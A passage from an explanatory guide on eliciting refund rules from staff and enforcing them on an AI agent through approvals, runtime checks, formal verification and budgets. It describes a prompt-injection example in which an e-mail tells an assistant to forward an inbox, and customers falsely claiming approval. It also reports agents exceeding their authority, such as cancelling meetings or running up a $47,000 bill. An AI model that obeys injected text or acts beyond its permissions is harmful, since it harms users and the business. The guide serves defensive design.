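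These results don't show that fatigue was the cause. The session took about eleven minutes, and the group with the most requests was the strictest. The groups also weren't fully comparable, since Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that set rules, and those people saw a request only where their own rule was "ask". Some approvals were probably deliberate. All 31 people in that group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm a flight approved it, and many travellers would be glad of the call. The study does show that being asked doesn't guarantee a refusal, even early in the day.

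It also warns the elicitor that "ask first" is the comfortable answer, because a manager going through the authority tiers can choose it for almost everything without deciding what the agent may do. For each "ask first" entry, the elicitor should ask the supervisor, "When did you last say no to one of these?" If she never has, either the errors are rare or she doesn't catch them, and the review achieves little either way.

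A long run of approvals isn't a reason to let the agent act alone. Software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. A supervisor who approves 200 actions in a row may have agreed with each one, or she may have stopped reading the prompts early on.

The most direct remedy is to send fewer requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that its programming agent sent 84 per cent fewer requests when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can damage. Refunds are not made in a sandbox, but the £5,000 daily ceiling similarly limits the damage from small refunds that nobody reviews.

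The remaining requests should be easy to judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each request describe the action plainly, show whether it can be undone, give the agent's reasons, and let the supervisor edit the details as well as approve or reject the action. For the camera, the supervisor should see "Refund £350 for camera and lens; lens not returned" and be able to correct the amount.

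*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, adding deliberate friction, monitoring for careless approvals, and keeping reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from an approval. The retailer could require a reason for every approval above £500 and check approvals that took less than ten seconds. It could also tell supervisors that it will sometimes include requests known to be wrong, then count how many they catch, to replace the guess of 75 per cent with a measured rate.

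### When nobody answers: the Electric Elves

In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California used software assistants called the Electric Elves and learned what happens when an agent asks a question and gets no reply. Each person's agent, called Friday, could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. The researchers meant to study how agents coordinate with each other. A retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), lists deciding when an agent should act alone among the problems the team had not expected.

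*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a first version of Friday that learned from its users' answers. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to learn one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. Early tests went well. But when its rules required it to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether its user was coming.

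The team added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided alone. In continuous use, this version made some memorable mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Another got no answer within five minutes and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the annoyance to everyone else.
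- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

Two of these errors came from the time limit. The agent had asked because it was a poor judge of the matter, and waiting five minutes without a reply did not improve its judgment. The limit also didn't depend on where people were. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their office computer and an hour to answer one on a handheld device. If response times follow the exponential distribution that Scerri and colleagues assume, 63 per cent of people at their desks would answer within five minutes, but only 8 per cent of people elsewhere would.

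The replacement planned a whole sequence of steps. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by fifteen minutes to gain time, ask again, and then decide. The designers estimated how good the user's and the agent's decisions would be, how likely the user was to answer at each moment, how much waiting would inconvenience the others, and how disruptive a postponement would be. They then used a planning method called a Markov decision process to calculate the best step for each of 2,800 possible situations per meeting. They treated each further postponement as more disruptive and ruled out a fourth.

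In the designers' model, no single sequence was best in every situation. For a small meeting with the user in her office, asking first and then deciding alone if necessary scored 41.9, compared with 14.8 for deciding alone from the start and −277 for waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored no better than deciding alone.

Scerri and colleagues also worked out that an agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from further waiting outweighs the benefit of the person's better judgement. In a meeting room that point comes quickly, because each minute of waiting does more harm than the last. The point may never come if the harm builds at a constant rate and an answer remains just as likely as before. A £600 refund is closer to this steady case, since a third hour of waiting is about as annoying as the second. The agent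 should therefore leave the decision with people and try another person, at least until a legal deadline for paying approaches.

About ten people used the new version over seven months, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Agents acting alone usually made half or more of the postponements. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier disasters happened again, and that the remaining errors were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison by the system's builders, who were also among its users, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the planning. Some users adapted to their agents by coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late.

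Few companies would need such an elaborate calculation. The team found that conditions hardly varied when agents chose presenters for research meetings, and that three lines of code that asked a person and then decided gave nearly the same results as the calculation. Refund approvals are probably regular enough to use one fixed sequence for each trigger.

Scerri and colleagues thought that users often knew better than designers when an agent should not act alone, but could hardly express this as probabilities and costs. They built a tool that let users forbid an action in a chosen situation. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and others forbade them to act alone in certain situations. For example, a user who always answers when she is in her office at the time of a meeting could require Friday to ask her then. The planner then found the best sequence that obeyed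 these prohibitions, and avoided steps that could lead to a situation where every action was forbidden.

### A rule the manager can approve

The returns manager uses the same kind of prohibition. Whatever the delay, the agent may not pay a refund that is waiting for approval. With that settled, the remaining parts for online refunds are mostly a matter of working hours:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
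| Trigger | More than £200 in total per order; different names on card and order; a faulty item after 30 days; a gift receipt without an order number; a third refund to one address in a week; no record that covers the case |
| Recipient | The supervisor on duty, then a supervisor at another branch; the returns manager for anything above £1,000 |
| Information | What the agent proposes, the amount, both names, the serial number, and which trigger applied |
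| Time limit | Two working hours for each supervisor |
| Meanwhile | Keep the item on hold and tell the customer when to expect a decision |
| No answer | Move the request to the top of the next morning's queue, and alert the manager after one working day |

Above £1,000 the agent still never pays, but it no longer turns the customer away. The customer with the £600 sofa gets a message at eleven at night promising a decision by the next afternoon. The supervisors have to confirm they can keep that promise in the week after Christmas, when the queue is longest.

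## Turning answers into rules that software can check

The returns manager approved an escalation rule that a supervisor can follow, but the payment system can't apply it and still pays any refund the agent requests. Somebody has to translate the rule into conditions that ordinary software can check before each payment. Every step of that translation can lose part of what the clerk meant, often without any sign in the finished rule.

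### From a sentence to a check

When the elicitor asked about the £200 limit, a clerk said, "Anything over two hundred, I ring my supervisor first." A structured statement spells out what she took for granted: if a refund would take the order's total refunds above £200, a supervisor must approve the amount of that refund before the agent pays it. Here "anything" means the order's total refunds, and "ring" means getting approval, since an unanswered call doesn't count. But the statement leaves out her reason. If she rings because expensive items attract fraud, she might also want to ring about a £190 phone, so the elicitor should keep her words and her reason with the statement.

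The next step is a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In this notation ¬ means "not", G means "always", F means "at some point" and U means "until". A programmer's first attempt might be:

¬pay_over_200 U approved

This means that no refund over £200 goes out until an approval arrives. It has two faults. U requires the approval to arrive eventually, so a quiet day with no large refunds and no approvals would break the rule. The weaker operator W drops that requirement, because "A W B" is also true if A simply holds forever. The second fault is more expensive. Once a supervisor has approved anything, the formula forbids nothing more, so an approval for a £350 camera at ten o'clock would also cover a £900 sofa at eleven. Each refund *x* therefore needs its own copy:

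¬pay(*x*) W approved(*x*), for every refund *x* that takes its order above £200

The formula now specifies the sequence of events exactly, but it no longer includes the arithmetic. It treats "this refund takes the total refunded on the order above £200" as either true or false, and another program has to work out which.

The last step puts a check between the agent and the payment tool. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for such checks, in which each rule has a trigger, conditions to test and a response. With invented names for the conditions and actions, the refund rule would look like this:

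```
rule @large_refund
trigger IssueRefund
check
    order_total_above_200
    !approved_for_this_amount
enforce
    invoke_action(ask_supervisor)
end
```

When the agent calls the refund tool, the software holds the call and tests both conditions (the exclamation mark means "not"). If both are true, it sends a request to the supervisor instead of paying. AgentSpec can also stop the agent, have the language model reconsider, or ask the user to confirm. Asking the user would be a mistake here because the user is the customer, who would gladly confirm the refund. It makes sense in Wang and colleagues' own example, where an assistant has to send $100 of the user's money to Bob. The assistant asks for confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member, in case it has the wrong Bob.

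The returns manager could read this rule and agree with it without knowing how the code behind `order_total_above_200` calculates the total. If the code counts only the current day's refunds, a customer who returns two £150 items on successive days gets both refunds without approval. The manager should therefore also see each condition explained in words, with an example.

### Why the rule can't stay in the prompt

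Whatever the customer writes, a software check blocks a refund over £200 unless there is an approval record, which only the supervisor's own software can create. The retailer could instead write "Never refund more than £200 without approval" in the agent's prompt, the text that the language model reads before it acts. The model would usually comply, but it also reads the customer's messages and might act on a false claim that a supervisor has just approved the refund by phone.

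The instruction is still worth keeping because an agent that has it can tell the customer right away that a supervisor has to decide, and it doesn't waste time on tool calls that the check will block.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, measured how well such checks stop deliberate attacks. In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarise some e-mails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Their system, Progent, compares each tool call with a list of permitted tools and arguments. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, it cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and on a second set from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents did their legitimate tasks about as well as before. These tests compared agents with and without the check, so they don't measure how much of the same protection a well-written prompt would give.

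Progent blocks any call that matches none of its rules, whereas an AgentSpec rule acts only on the calls that trigger it. If the elicitor overlooked a tool that issues store credit, Progent would refuse store credit until somebody noticed, while AgentSpec would let the agent issue it without limit. For tools that move money, blocking by default does less harm when a rule is missing.

A fixed list of permissions is awkward when the task becomes clear only during the conversation. Progent has a language model draft the permissions from the user's request and revise them as information arrives. Once a customer has given an order number, the refund agent's permissions could shrink to that order. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the revised list allows any call that the old one did not. A revision that allows no new calls takes effect at once, but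 somebody has to approve one that does, such as a revision allowing a refund to a second card. In the AgentDojo tests, 6 per cent of revisions needed approval. An attacker who fools the model can therefore make it propose wider permissions, but these take effect only if somebody approves them or the company has set Progent to accept every proposal.

None of this helps if the original rules are wrong. Progent includes a type checker for rules and a tool that looks for overlapping conditions, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) still describes writing Progent's rules by hand as error-prone.

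Some rules can be built into the agent's tools. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that extracts chemical recipes from research papers. The software turns a formal description of the field into tools, and the agent can add or change records only through them. When a call breaks a rule, the tool returns an explanation that the agent can use to correct it. A retailer could similarly build a refund tool that accepts only an order number and an item, and looks up the card and the amount itself. The agent then couldn't send money to the wrong card, even if a customer persuaded it to try.

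Every check also depends on the data it reads. If the agent can still correct delivery dates, it can get around even a well-written check on the 30-day limit.

### Constraints in plain language, marked hard or soft

Few practitioners could write temporal logic. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *U-Define*, tested a system in which people type their constraints in plain English and mark each one as hard or soft. The system then makes a plan, such as an itinerary for a family holiday, and checks it against the constraints. An earlier version had fill-in templates and a strictness slider, but users struggled to choose a precise value.

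A small language model, trained for the purpose, translates each hard constraint into temporal logic. The system then translates the result back into English, and the user accepts or deletes it. GPT-4 writes three candidate plans and converts them into the notation of a model checker, a program that examines every situation a described system can reach and reports any that breaks a rule. For soft constraints, GPT-4 rates each plan from one to five stars and explains the rating. The model checker's answer is exact, but it applies only to the translated constraint and plan, both of which language models produced.

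Lee and colleagues report 83 per cent accuracy for translating rules into logic. This figure measures how closely the characters of 36 translated rules matched versions that the researchers had written, so it is a poor measure of whether the translations kept the rules' meaning. For example, deleting the ¬ ("not") from the refund formula changes only one character but turns a ban on paying before approval into a duty to do so.

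They report that the model made no mistakes with the temporal operators. In 13 cases it chose the wrong name for a fact, such as "mom_external_battery_charger" for "mom_takes_battery_charger". A person would see that these mean the same thing, but a checker treats them as unrelated, so the rule could test a fact that no plan mentions. Four translations left out a logical connection. One constraint required the cook to get a snack during the cooking, but a snack at any time would have satisfied the translation. A user who reads the English version quickly could miss this difference.

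In the first study, 12 people planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Each tried four versions of the system in random order: the full system with both soft and hard constraints, one with only soft constraints, one with only hard constraints, and one with neither. They rated the full system significantly higher than the version with neither for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, and significantly higher than the version with only hard constraints for usefulness and satisfaction. Adding formal checks for hard constraints to the version with only soft constraints did not significantly raise any rating, but people made fewer corrections. The study did not measure how many of the final plans obeyed the constraints.

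However, each check took about three minutes, which discouraged people from experimenting. Half of the participants were especially frustrated when the system misread a hard constraint or missed a violation, because they had assumed it would always enforce such constraints. Lee and colleagues conclude that designers should use hard constraints sparingly.

The second study is closer to the retailer's situation. Six experts, with 3 to 32 years of experience, each spent about an hour on a planning task from their own work. They were two university programme managers, an academic adviser, a grants accountant, a construction superintendent and an interior designer. The study had no comparison version. The experts relied far more on hard constraints than soft ones, because their work consists largely of regulations, budgets, deadlines and procedures. They found soft constraints harder to put into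 words and often left them blank, although three found them helpful for small adjustments.

All six experts struggled with the number of hard constraints they had to remember and enter. They followed many on "autopilot" and couldn't recall them all when asked. Four simplified their tasks, partly for lack of time. The system also lacked background knowledge the experts had assumed it had. It treated "one year" as twelve months when a programme manager meant a nine-month academic year, and it allowed a week to install a toilet, which usually takes a day.

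Many of the experts' rules did not fit temporal logic. A budget of $3,500 requires arithmetic, "at least one faculty speaker" requires counting, and a permit that takes a month requires measuring duration. The system failed to verify constraints more often than in the first study, which probably contributed to the experts' lower ratings of its performance.

The refund rules have the same problem. Most of them need something other than temporal logic:

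| Refund rule | What can test it |
|---|---|
| A supervisor approves before the agent pays | Temporal logic, or a search for an approval record |
| At most 30 days since delivery; at most £5,000 a day | Arithmetic on stored data |
| Try a second supervisor after two working hours | A timer and a calendar |
| The item has passed inspection | An entry that someone in the warehouse makes |
| Offer a replacement first if the customer seems open to one | A person or a judging model, reading a sample of conversations afterwards |

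Five of the six experts suggested templates for recurring rules, and two wanted to import constraints from tools such as spreadsheets. The closed questions that NASA's engineers designed are one such template, and they would spare a clerk from recalling every rule unprompted. If she leaves the soft constraints blank, the elicitor shouldn't conclude that the desk is never flexible, because the clerks who let £205 refunds through might well have written down £200 as a hard limit.

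### Finding rules that can't both be obeyed

Rules that are sensible individually can contradict each other, especially when they come from different people. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a way to find such contradictions before anyone builds the agent. They call these SLEEC rules, after the five kinds of norm in the title. Each rule names an event, a response and, if needed, a deadline, and can have exceptions that begin with "unless". Ethicists, lawyers, developers and users agree on the rules, and software then checks them.

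Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding the person on the floor, but if the person doesn't agree, the robot must not call during those four minutes.

Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off 30 seconds later. The first rule requires a call within two and a half minutes of the fall, but the second forbids any call until four minutes have passed, so no robot could obey both. (The paper's table of rules sets the ban at four minutes and its text says three, but the rules conflict either way.) Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves time to respond to the alarm.

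The software finds such cases by translating the rules into a formal language in which time passes in ticks. A model checker then goes through the possible sequences of events, such as a fall followed by an alarm or an alarm followed by a fall. If it reaches a point where no next step satisfies both rules, it has found a conflict. The elicitor can retell the sequence that led there as a short story to a carer who knows no logic.

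The same program finds redundant rules, which an agent obeys automatically by obeying another rule. At the returns desk, "ask a supervisor about refunds above £500" is redundant if the agent must already ask about refunds above £200. The elicitor should find out where the £500 rule came from before deleting it, because whoever supplied it may have meant that refunds above £500 need a more senior person.

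A second program checks all the rules together against two lists that people have to write, one of things that must never happen and one of things that must remain possible. This check showed that the robot could never call for help if the person was unconscious, because an unconscious person can't agree to anything. The corrected rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and doesn't agree. The robot therefore needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. The refund agent must likewise distinguish a supervisor who refuses from one who hasn't answered.

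These programs can't detect a missing rule unless somebody has listed the harm it would prevent. If nobody has mentioned reattached tags, for example, the refund rules will pass every check without covering them. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the method with a few rules but don't report how often larger sets contain conflicts, or how long people take to resolve them.

### A faulty dishwasher on a Saturday

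The retailer promises on its website to refund faulty goods within 24 hours of confirming the fault. The agent must also ask a supervisor to approve any refund above £200. Suppose the supervisors who approve online refunds work from nine to five, Monday to Friday. At ten on Saturday morning, the warehouse confirms that a returned £350 dishwasher is faulty. The refund is due by ten on Sunday morning, but nobody can approve it until nine on Monday, so the agent cannot meet the deadline without breaking the approval rule.

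Someone would probably have thought of weekends without any software, but it is harder to see exactly when the problem starts and ends. If a supervisor may take two working hours to answer, a fault that the warehouse confirms after 3 p.m. on Friday may get no decision before Monday. Even a fault confirmed at 10:30 a.m. on Sunday may miss its deadline, because the supervisor has until 11 a.m. on Monday. The rules can therefore conflict for 44 hours a week, over a quarter of the time. For the same reason, when customers write on Friday or Saturday night, the agent can't keep its promise of a decision by the next afternoon.

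A model checker can find this conflict only if the elicitor has entered the supervisors' working hours. If the description assumes that approvals always arrive within a day, the two rules appear compatible.

The returns manager has to decide how to resolve the conflict. She has already ruled out paying without approval. She could put a supervisor on call at weekends or, if the 24 hours are only the company's own promise and not a legal duty, change what the promise covers. She chooses to make large refunds an exception and corrects the website. In SLEEC form, with invented names, the new rule is:

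```
when FaultConfirmed then IssueRefund within 24 hours
unless above200 then AskSupervisor within 10 minutes
```

This removes the conflict but creates a gap, because no rule now requires anyone to pay a refund above £200, even after a supervisor has approved it. The second SLEEC program could detect this if the list of things that must not happen included "an approved refund is never paid". The manager closes the gap by adding a rule that the agent must pay within an hour of approval.

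A check in front of the payment tool can't enforce a payment deadline, because it can block a payment but can't start one. That requires separate software that starts the payment or alerts a person before the deadline.

### Having a language model write the action model

Planning software also needs an action model, and a language model can draft one from a description in plain English. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, tested how good such drafts are. They gave three language models descriptions of eight planning problems, some of them well known and some new. They then compared each draft with a correct action model, using this score:

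½ × (share of correct plans that work in the draft + share of the draft's plans that are correct)

Suppose a draft leaves out the inspection that must come before a refund. It still accepts every correct plan, so the first share is 100 per cent, but it also allows plans that skip the inspection, so the second share is lower. Allowing wrong plans is the more dangerous error for an agent, and the average of the two shares can hide it. A draft that accepts every correct plan but produces only wrong ones still scores 50 per cent.

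| Model | Average score without feedback | With the best kind of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | 54% | 72% |
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 46% | 66% |
| deepseek-chat (DeepSeek) | 44% | 51% |

Perfect drafts were uncommon. GPT-5-mini produced 17 in 160 attempts without feedback and 35 with the most effective kind of feedback. The models tested are not the strongest available, so better ones may make fewer errors.

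Oswald and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback. The first identified the step at which a correct plan failed in the draft, or reported that the plan didn't reach its goal. The second stated only that a plan must include at least one of certain actions. With GPT-5-mini, the second did slightly better, averaging 71 to 72 per cent against 64 to 68 for the first. Giving both kinds did not raise the average further.

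That is promising for practitioners, because a clerk who couldn't find a faulty precondition in code could easily say, "You can't get from a returned lamp to a refund without somebody inspecting it." But software generated all the feedback in the experiment from the correct action model, which a retailer wouldn't have. A clerk would make mistakes and might not notice that the inspection was missing. Oswald and colleagues plan to test the method with non-experts but haven't yet.

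Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, reviewed about 80 papers and found that action models are inherently harder to generate than descriptions of a particular task. They warn that a single draft may miss constraints and recommend generating several and refining them. Where two drafts differ, the elicitor can ask the clerk about a case that would show which is right.

Language models are better at translating goals. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, mostly for planning problems from video games and standard competitions. People who had never used the planning language wrote more than half of the goals. Six models from 2025 translated 92 to 96 per cent of the goals correctly. Balyo and colleagues still think experts are needed for the action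 models.

Half of the 90 goals were impossible to express with the facts and objects available, and the correct response was to point this out. Each model still wrote formulas for two to four of these goals. The models made many more such errors before the researchers added examples to the prompt of why a goal might be impossible to express. A prompt for translating refund rules should also let the model report that a rule can't be expressed. If the vocabulary contains no fact for "regular customer", the model should report that and leave the definition to the clerk.

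Models that write safety rules also leave some out. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1, by now an old model, a few examples and had it write AgentSpec rules for household robots. About 96 per cent of the actions its rules flagged were in fact hazardous, but the rules missed 29 per cent of all hazardous actions. The researchers' own rules stopped every hazardous action in the same kind of task. A person reviewing o1's rules one by one would have found little wrong with them, because the main problem was missing rules.

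### Budgets

To enforce a limit on resources, software needs a running total of what the agent has used as well as a rule. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill, because nobody had set a budget or a stopping condition. The paper proposes a contract for each agent that specifies its inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, duration, success criteria and stopping conditions. The contract ends when the agent succeeds, exceeds a limit, runs out of time or is ordered to stop.

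Ye and Tan enforce an agent's budget in two ways. The prompt states how much of the budget remains, which may help the agent economise, but language models often exceed such budgets when they are tight. A separate monitor therefore adds up consumption after each step and stops the agent once it has passed a limit. The monitor can be late, because nobody knows how many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) a call will use until it has finished. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. A refund is easier to control because its amount is known before it is paid, so a check can refuse any refund that would take the day's total above £5,000.

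In their largest experiment, Ye and Tan had pairs of agents write and review programs for 70 problems. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of review. Without it, agents had no token limit and up to six rounds. Agents with the contract used 90 per cent fewer tokens on average and solved 52.9 per cent of the problems, compared with 60.0 per cent without it. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. Agents with the contract used only about 3,500 tokens on average, far below the limit, so the reduction probably came mostly from the limit on rounds and the reminders in the prompt.

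When several agents share a budget, their individual limits must not add up to more than that budget. If the retailer runs three copies of its agent and each applies the £5,000 daily limit separately, together they can pay out £15,000 a day. Ye and Tan suggest dividing the budget, keeping 10 to 15 per cent in reserve and returning unused money to a common pool. Each copy could start with £1,500, which leaves £500 in reserve. If the copies share one running total instead, the check has to read the total and set the money aside in a single step. Otherwise two copies could both read £4,900 and each pay out another £100, taking the total to £5,100.

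In Ye and Tan's scheme, exceeding any limit ends an agent's contract. That would be too drastic for the retailer, whose agent can still look up orders and answer questions after it has paid out £5,000. The limit should apply only to the payment tool.

The daily limit of £5,000 also conflicts with the rule the manager has just added. On Monday afternoon, the agent has paid out £4,800 when a supervisor approves a £350 refund for the dishwasher. The agent now has an hour to pay a refund that would take the total to £5,150. It could have reserved the £350 when it asked for approval, but on a day when £3,000 of refunds are awaiting approval, that approach would leave only £2,000 for other customers. The elicitor asks the manager what the limit is for, and she explains that it caps how much the agent can lose without anyone reviewing the payments. A supervisor has reviewed the dishwasher refund,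 so the manager decides that approved refunds won't count towards the limit.

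## Testing the specification with the people who supplied it

By now, an elicitor, a manager and a programmer have each changed the clerks' refund rules. Software can search the rules for contradictions, but the clerks, their supervisor and the compliance officer have to confirm that the desk works by them. To do that, they need something easier to judge than code. The retailer should start with the easiest test, which is to read the rules aloud.

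### Reading the rules back

The elicitor reads each rule in plain words to the person who described it: "The agent pays without asking as long as the order's refunds total no more than £200, no more than 30 days have passed since delivery, the shop or warehouse has the item, the item has passed inspection, and the money goes to the card used for the purchase." That person corrects anything that sounds wrong, as in teach-back.

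Practitioners can check a rule by reading it as an English sentence only if the sentence matches the code. In the design for NASA's PRIDE editor, Bonasso and Boddy stored each relation once, with a name for the planning program and an English phrase for the user, such as "object is at location". The same entry therefore produces both the code and the words the flight controller reads.

A language model that explains finished code offers no such guarantee. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), models explained 587 policies that control who may open which files in Amazon's cloud, rebuilt each policy from its explanation, and then explained the rebuilt version. For models that reason at length, the two explanations were 91 to 96 per cent similar. But when the same models predicted whether a policy would allow a request,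 they were right only 59 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The retailer should generate its sentences from the stored rules, as PRIDE does.

Even an accurate sentence may get a "yes" from a clerk who hasn't thought through what it allows.

### Why a case is easier to judge than a rule

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people can check rules written in a form of temporal logic. They showed 62 people a simple game of capture the flag and a set of constraints on one team's movements, and asked whether every plan that obeyed the constraints would win. Participants could answer that the constraints were sound, that they allowed a losing plan, or that no plan could satisfy them. They were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Participants preferred an English translation to the formulas, but it didn't significantly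 improve their accuracy.

Participants also tended to approve constraints, so they were mostly right about sound ones and mostly wrong about ones that allowed a loss. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were about as confident when wrong as when right. In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, with and without feedback. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, and neither version made a significant difference.

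Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A clerk who hears the refund rule may likewise think of an ordinary kettle refund, decide that the rule handles it correctly, and approve the rule. She would have to consider every case the rule covers to approve it properly. Judging a single case is easier because she makes that kind of decision all day, and she can object if the rule ignores something that matters.

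Specialists make mistakes with formulas too. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a roboticist's introduction to temporal logic contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In its surveys, researchers got 15 per cent of their translations from formulas into English wrong, and 28 per cent of those from English into formulas. Students did worse, and in one group nine of eleven confused "until" with its weaker form, which is also the first mistake in the programmer's attempt at the refund rule.

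Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, also asked people to judge concrete sequences of events:

| Task | Wrong answers, students new to the notation | Wrong answers, mostly researchers at a symposium |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a given sequence satisfies a formula | 27% | 8% |
| Explain a formula in English | 48% | 20% |
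| Write a formula from an English sentence | 66% | 34% |

The two groups answered different questions, so only the differences within each column are informative. Part of those differences comes from guessing, since a yes/no answer is easier to guess than a formula. All three tasks also involved reading or writing a formula, whereas a clerk judging a refund needs no formula. The results therefore give only indirect support for using cases.

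Access rules cause similar problems. Vatsa and colleagues asked 41 people with software backgrounds to list everything that a policy allowed. Only 61 per cent got it right from reading the policy, because several restrictive statements drew attention away from a broad one that allowed access to every folder. All of them got it right with a summary that software had calculated from the policy, though they had already seen the policy by then. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on writing access rules, points out that administrators may not see how the rules affect one another.

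Practitioners may still be unable to evaluate a specification written in a more readable format. *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) evaluated food-safety rules written as test scenarios in Gherkin, a structured format that software developers use. The researchers recruited judges with software training because food-safety experts may lack the skills to evaluate such scenarios. The elicitor should therefore describe cases to practitioners as a colleague would.

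Judging cases doesn't automatically produce better rules either. *ConXsense* (2013) cites a study in which people's rules for sharing their location were right 59 per cent of the time, and only 65 per cent after they had reviewed actual decisions and revised the rules. At the retailer, the clerk should judge the cases, and the elicitor should rewrite the rules and test them on new cases.

### Replaying past cases

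The retailer draws 500 past requests at random, applies the specification to the recorded facts, and compares the results with what staff did. Suppose the two differ in 70 cases, and in 48 of these staff paid a refund that the specification doesn't allow. Most of the 48 are online returns that the customer posted within 30 days, but that reached the warehouse and passed inspection a few days later. The rule counts the days from delivery to the payment of the refund, so a customer who posts a kettle on day 29 loses her refund because the courier is slow. The clerks all approved this rule when the elicitor read it to them. The manager changes it to count up to the day the customer hands over the parcel.

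A specification can be right and still differ from what staff decided. Staff may have made a mistake, or the record may lack something they could see, such as a reattached tag. In some cases the manager has deliberately departed from past practice, as with the £205 refunds. The elicitor therefore shows each disputed case to a clerk without revealing either decision, and asks what she would do.

Agreement can also hide errors, because staff and specification may both be wrong. *Policy by Example* (Nadkarni, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to find decisions that may be mistaken. Eight expert users described situations involving their own data, such as a photo taken at home, and decided whether to allow each of five actions, such as copying the photo to an employer's cloud storage. They made 1,230 decisions. Software then looked for decisions that didn't match those in the most similar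 situations and asked the user to reconsider them. Users found five times as many errors this way as when they reviewed their decisions unaided. Eight users is a small sample, but the method suits the refund history. If staff refused a refund for one scratched toaster and refunded nine similar ones, the elicitor should ask about the refusal.

### Either side of each limit

Random cases rarely fall exactly on a limit, so the elicitor has to write some that do. Each pair changes one fact:

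| Limit | Just inside | Just outside | What the clerk adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Customer posts the parcel on day 30 | Customer posts it on day 31 | Day 31 is fine if the post office was shut on day 30 |
| £200 per order | £195 lamp and £5 postage | £195 lamp and £6 postage | "We never count the postage" |
| The card that paid | A replacement card for the same account | Her husband's card | The bank redirects the money to the new card |

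The remark about postage shows that the word "amount" in the record is ambiguous. The manager has to decide whether the £200 includes postage, and the programmer has to check what the code adds up.

Because people tend to approve, the elicitor should mix the cases and ask "What would you do?" instead of "Is this right?" Siu and colleagues suggest having people choose between several specifications, though they haven't tested this. The elicitor could describe two versions of the 30-day rule, one that counts to the day of posting and one that counts to the day of arrival, and ask the clerk to choose.

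The answers are worth keeping because they can be reused as tests. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) recommends working with domain experts in advance to define examples that should pass and examples that should fail, so that software can rerun them whenever the specification changes. The postage pair then tests the £200 limit after every change.

### An allowed action that would get an employee dismissed

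The tests so far rely on cases that somebody at the desk remembered or that the elicitor built from a known limit. To find a missing rule, the retailer gives the list of allowed actions to a practitioner it hasn't interviewed and asks, "What could this agent do, within these rules, that would get you sacked?" Employees obey many unwritten rules because they would lose their jobs if they broke them. An agent faces no such threat, so somebody has to write those rules down.

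Suppose the retailer asks a store detective to test the specification. After an hour, she describes a warehouse worker who buys a £190 coffee machine online and keeps it, but records it as returned and enters "passed inspection". The agent refunds his card because every permission condition appears to hold. A clerk who refunded her own purchases would be dismissed, but this was too obvious for anyone to mention. The retailer adds a rule that nobody may record the return or inspection of their own order.

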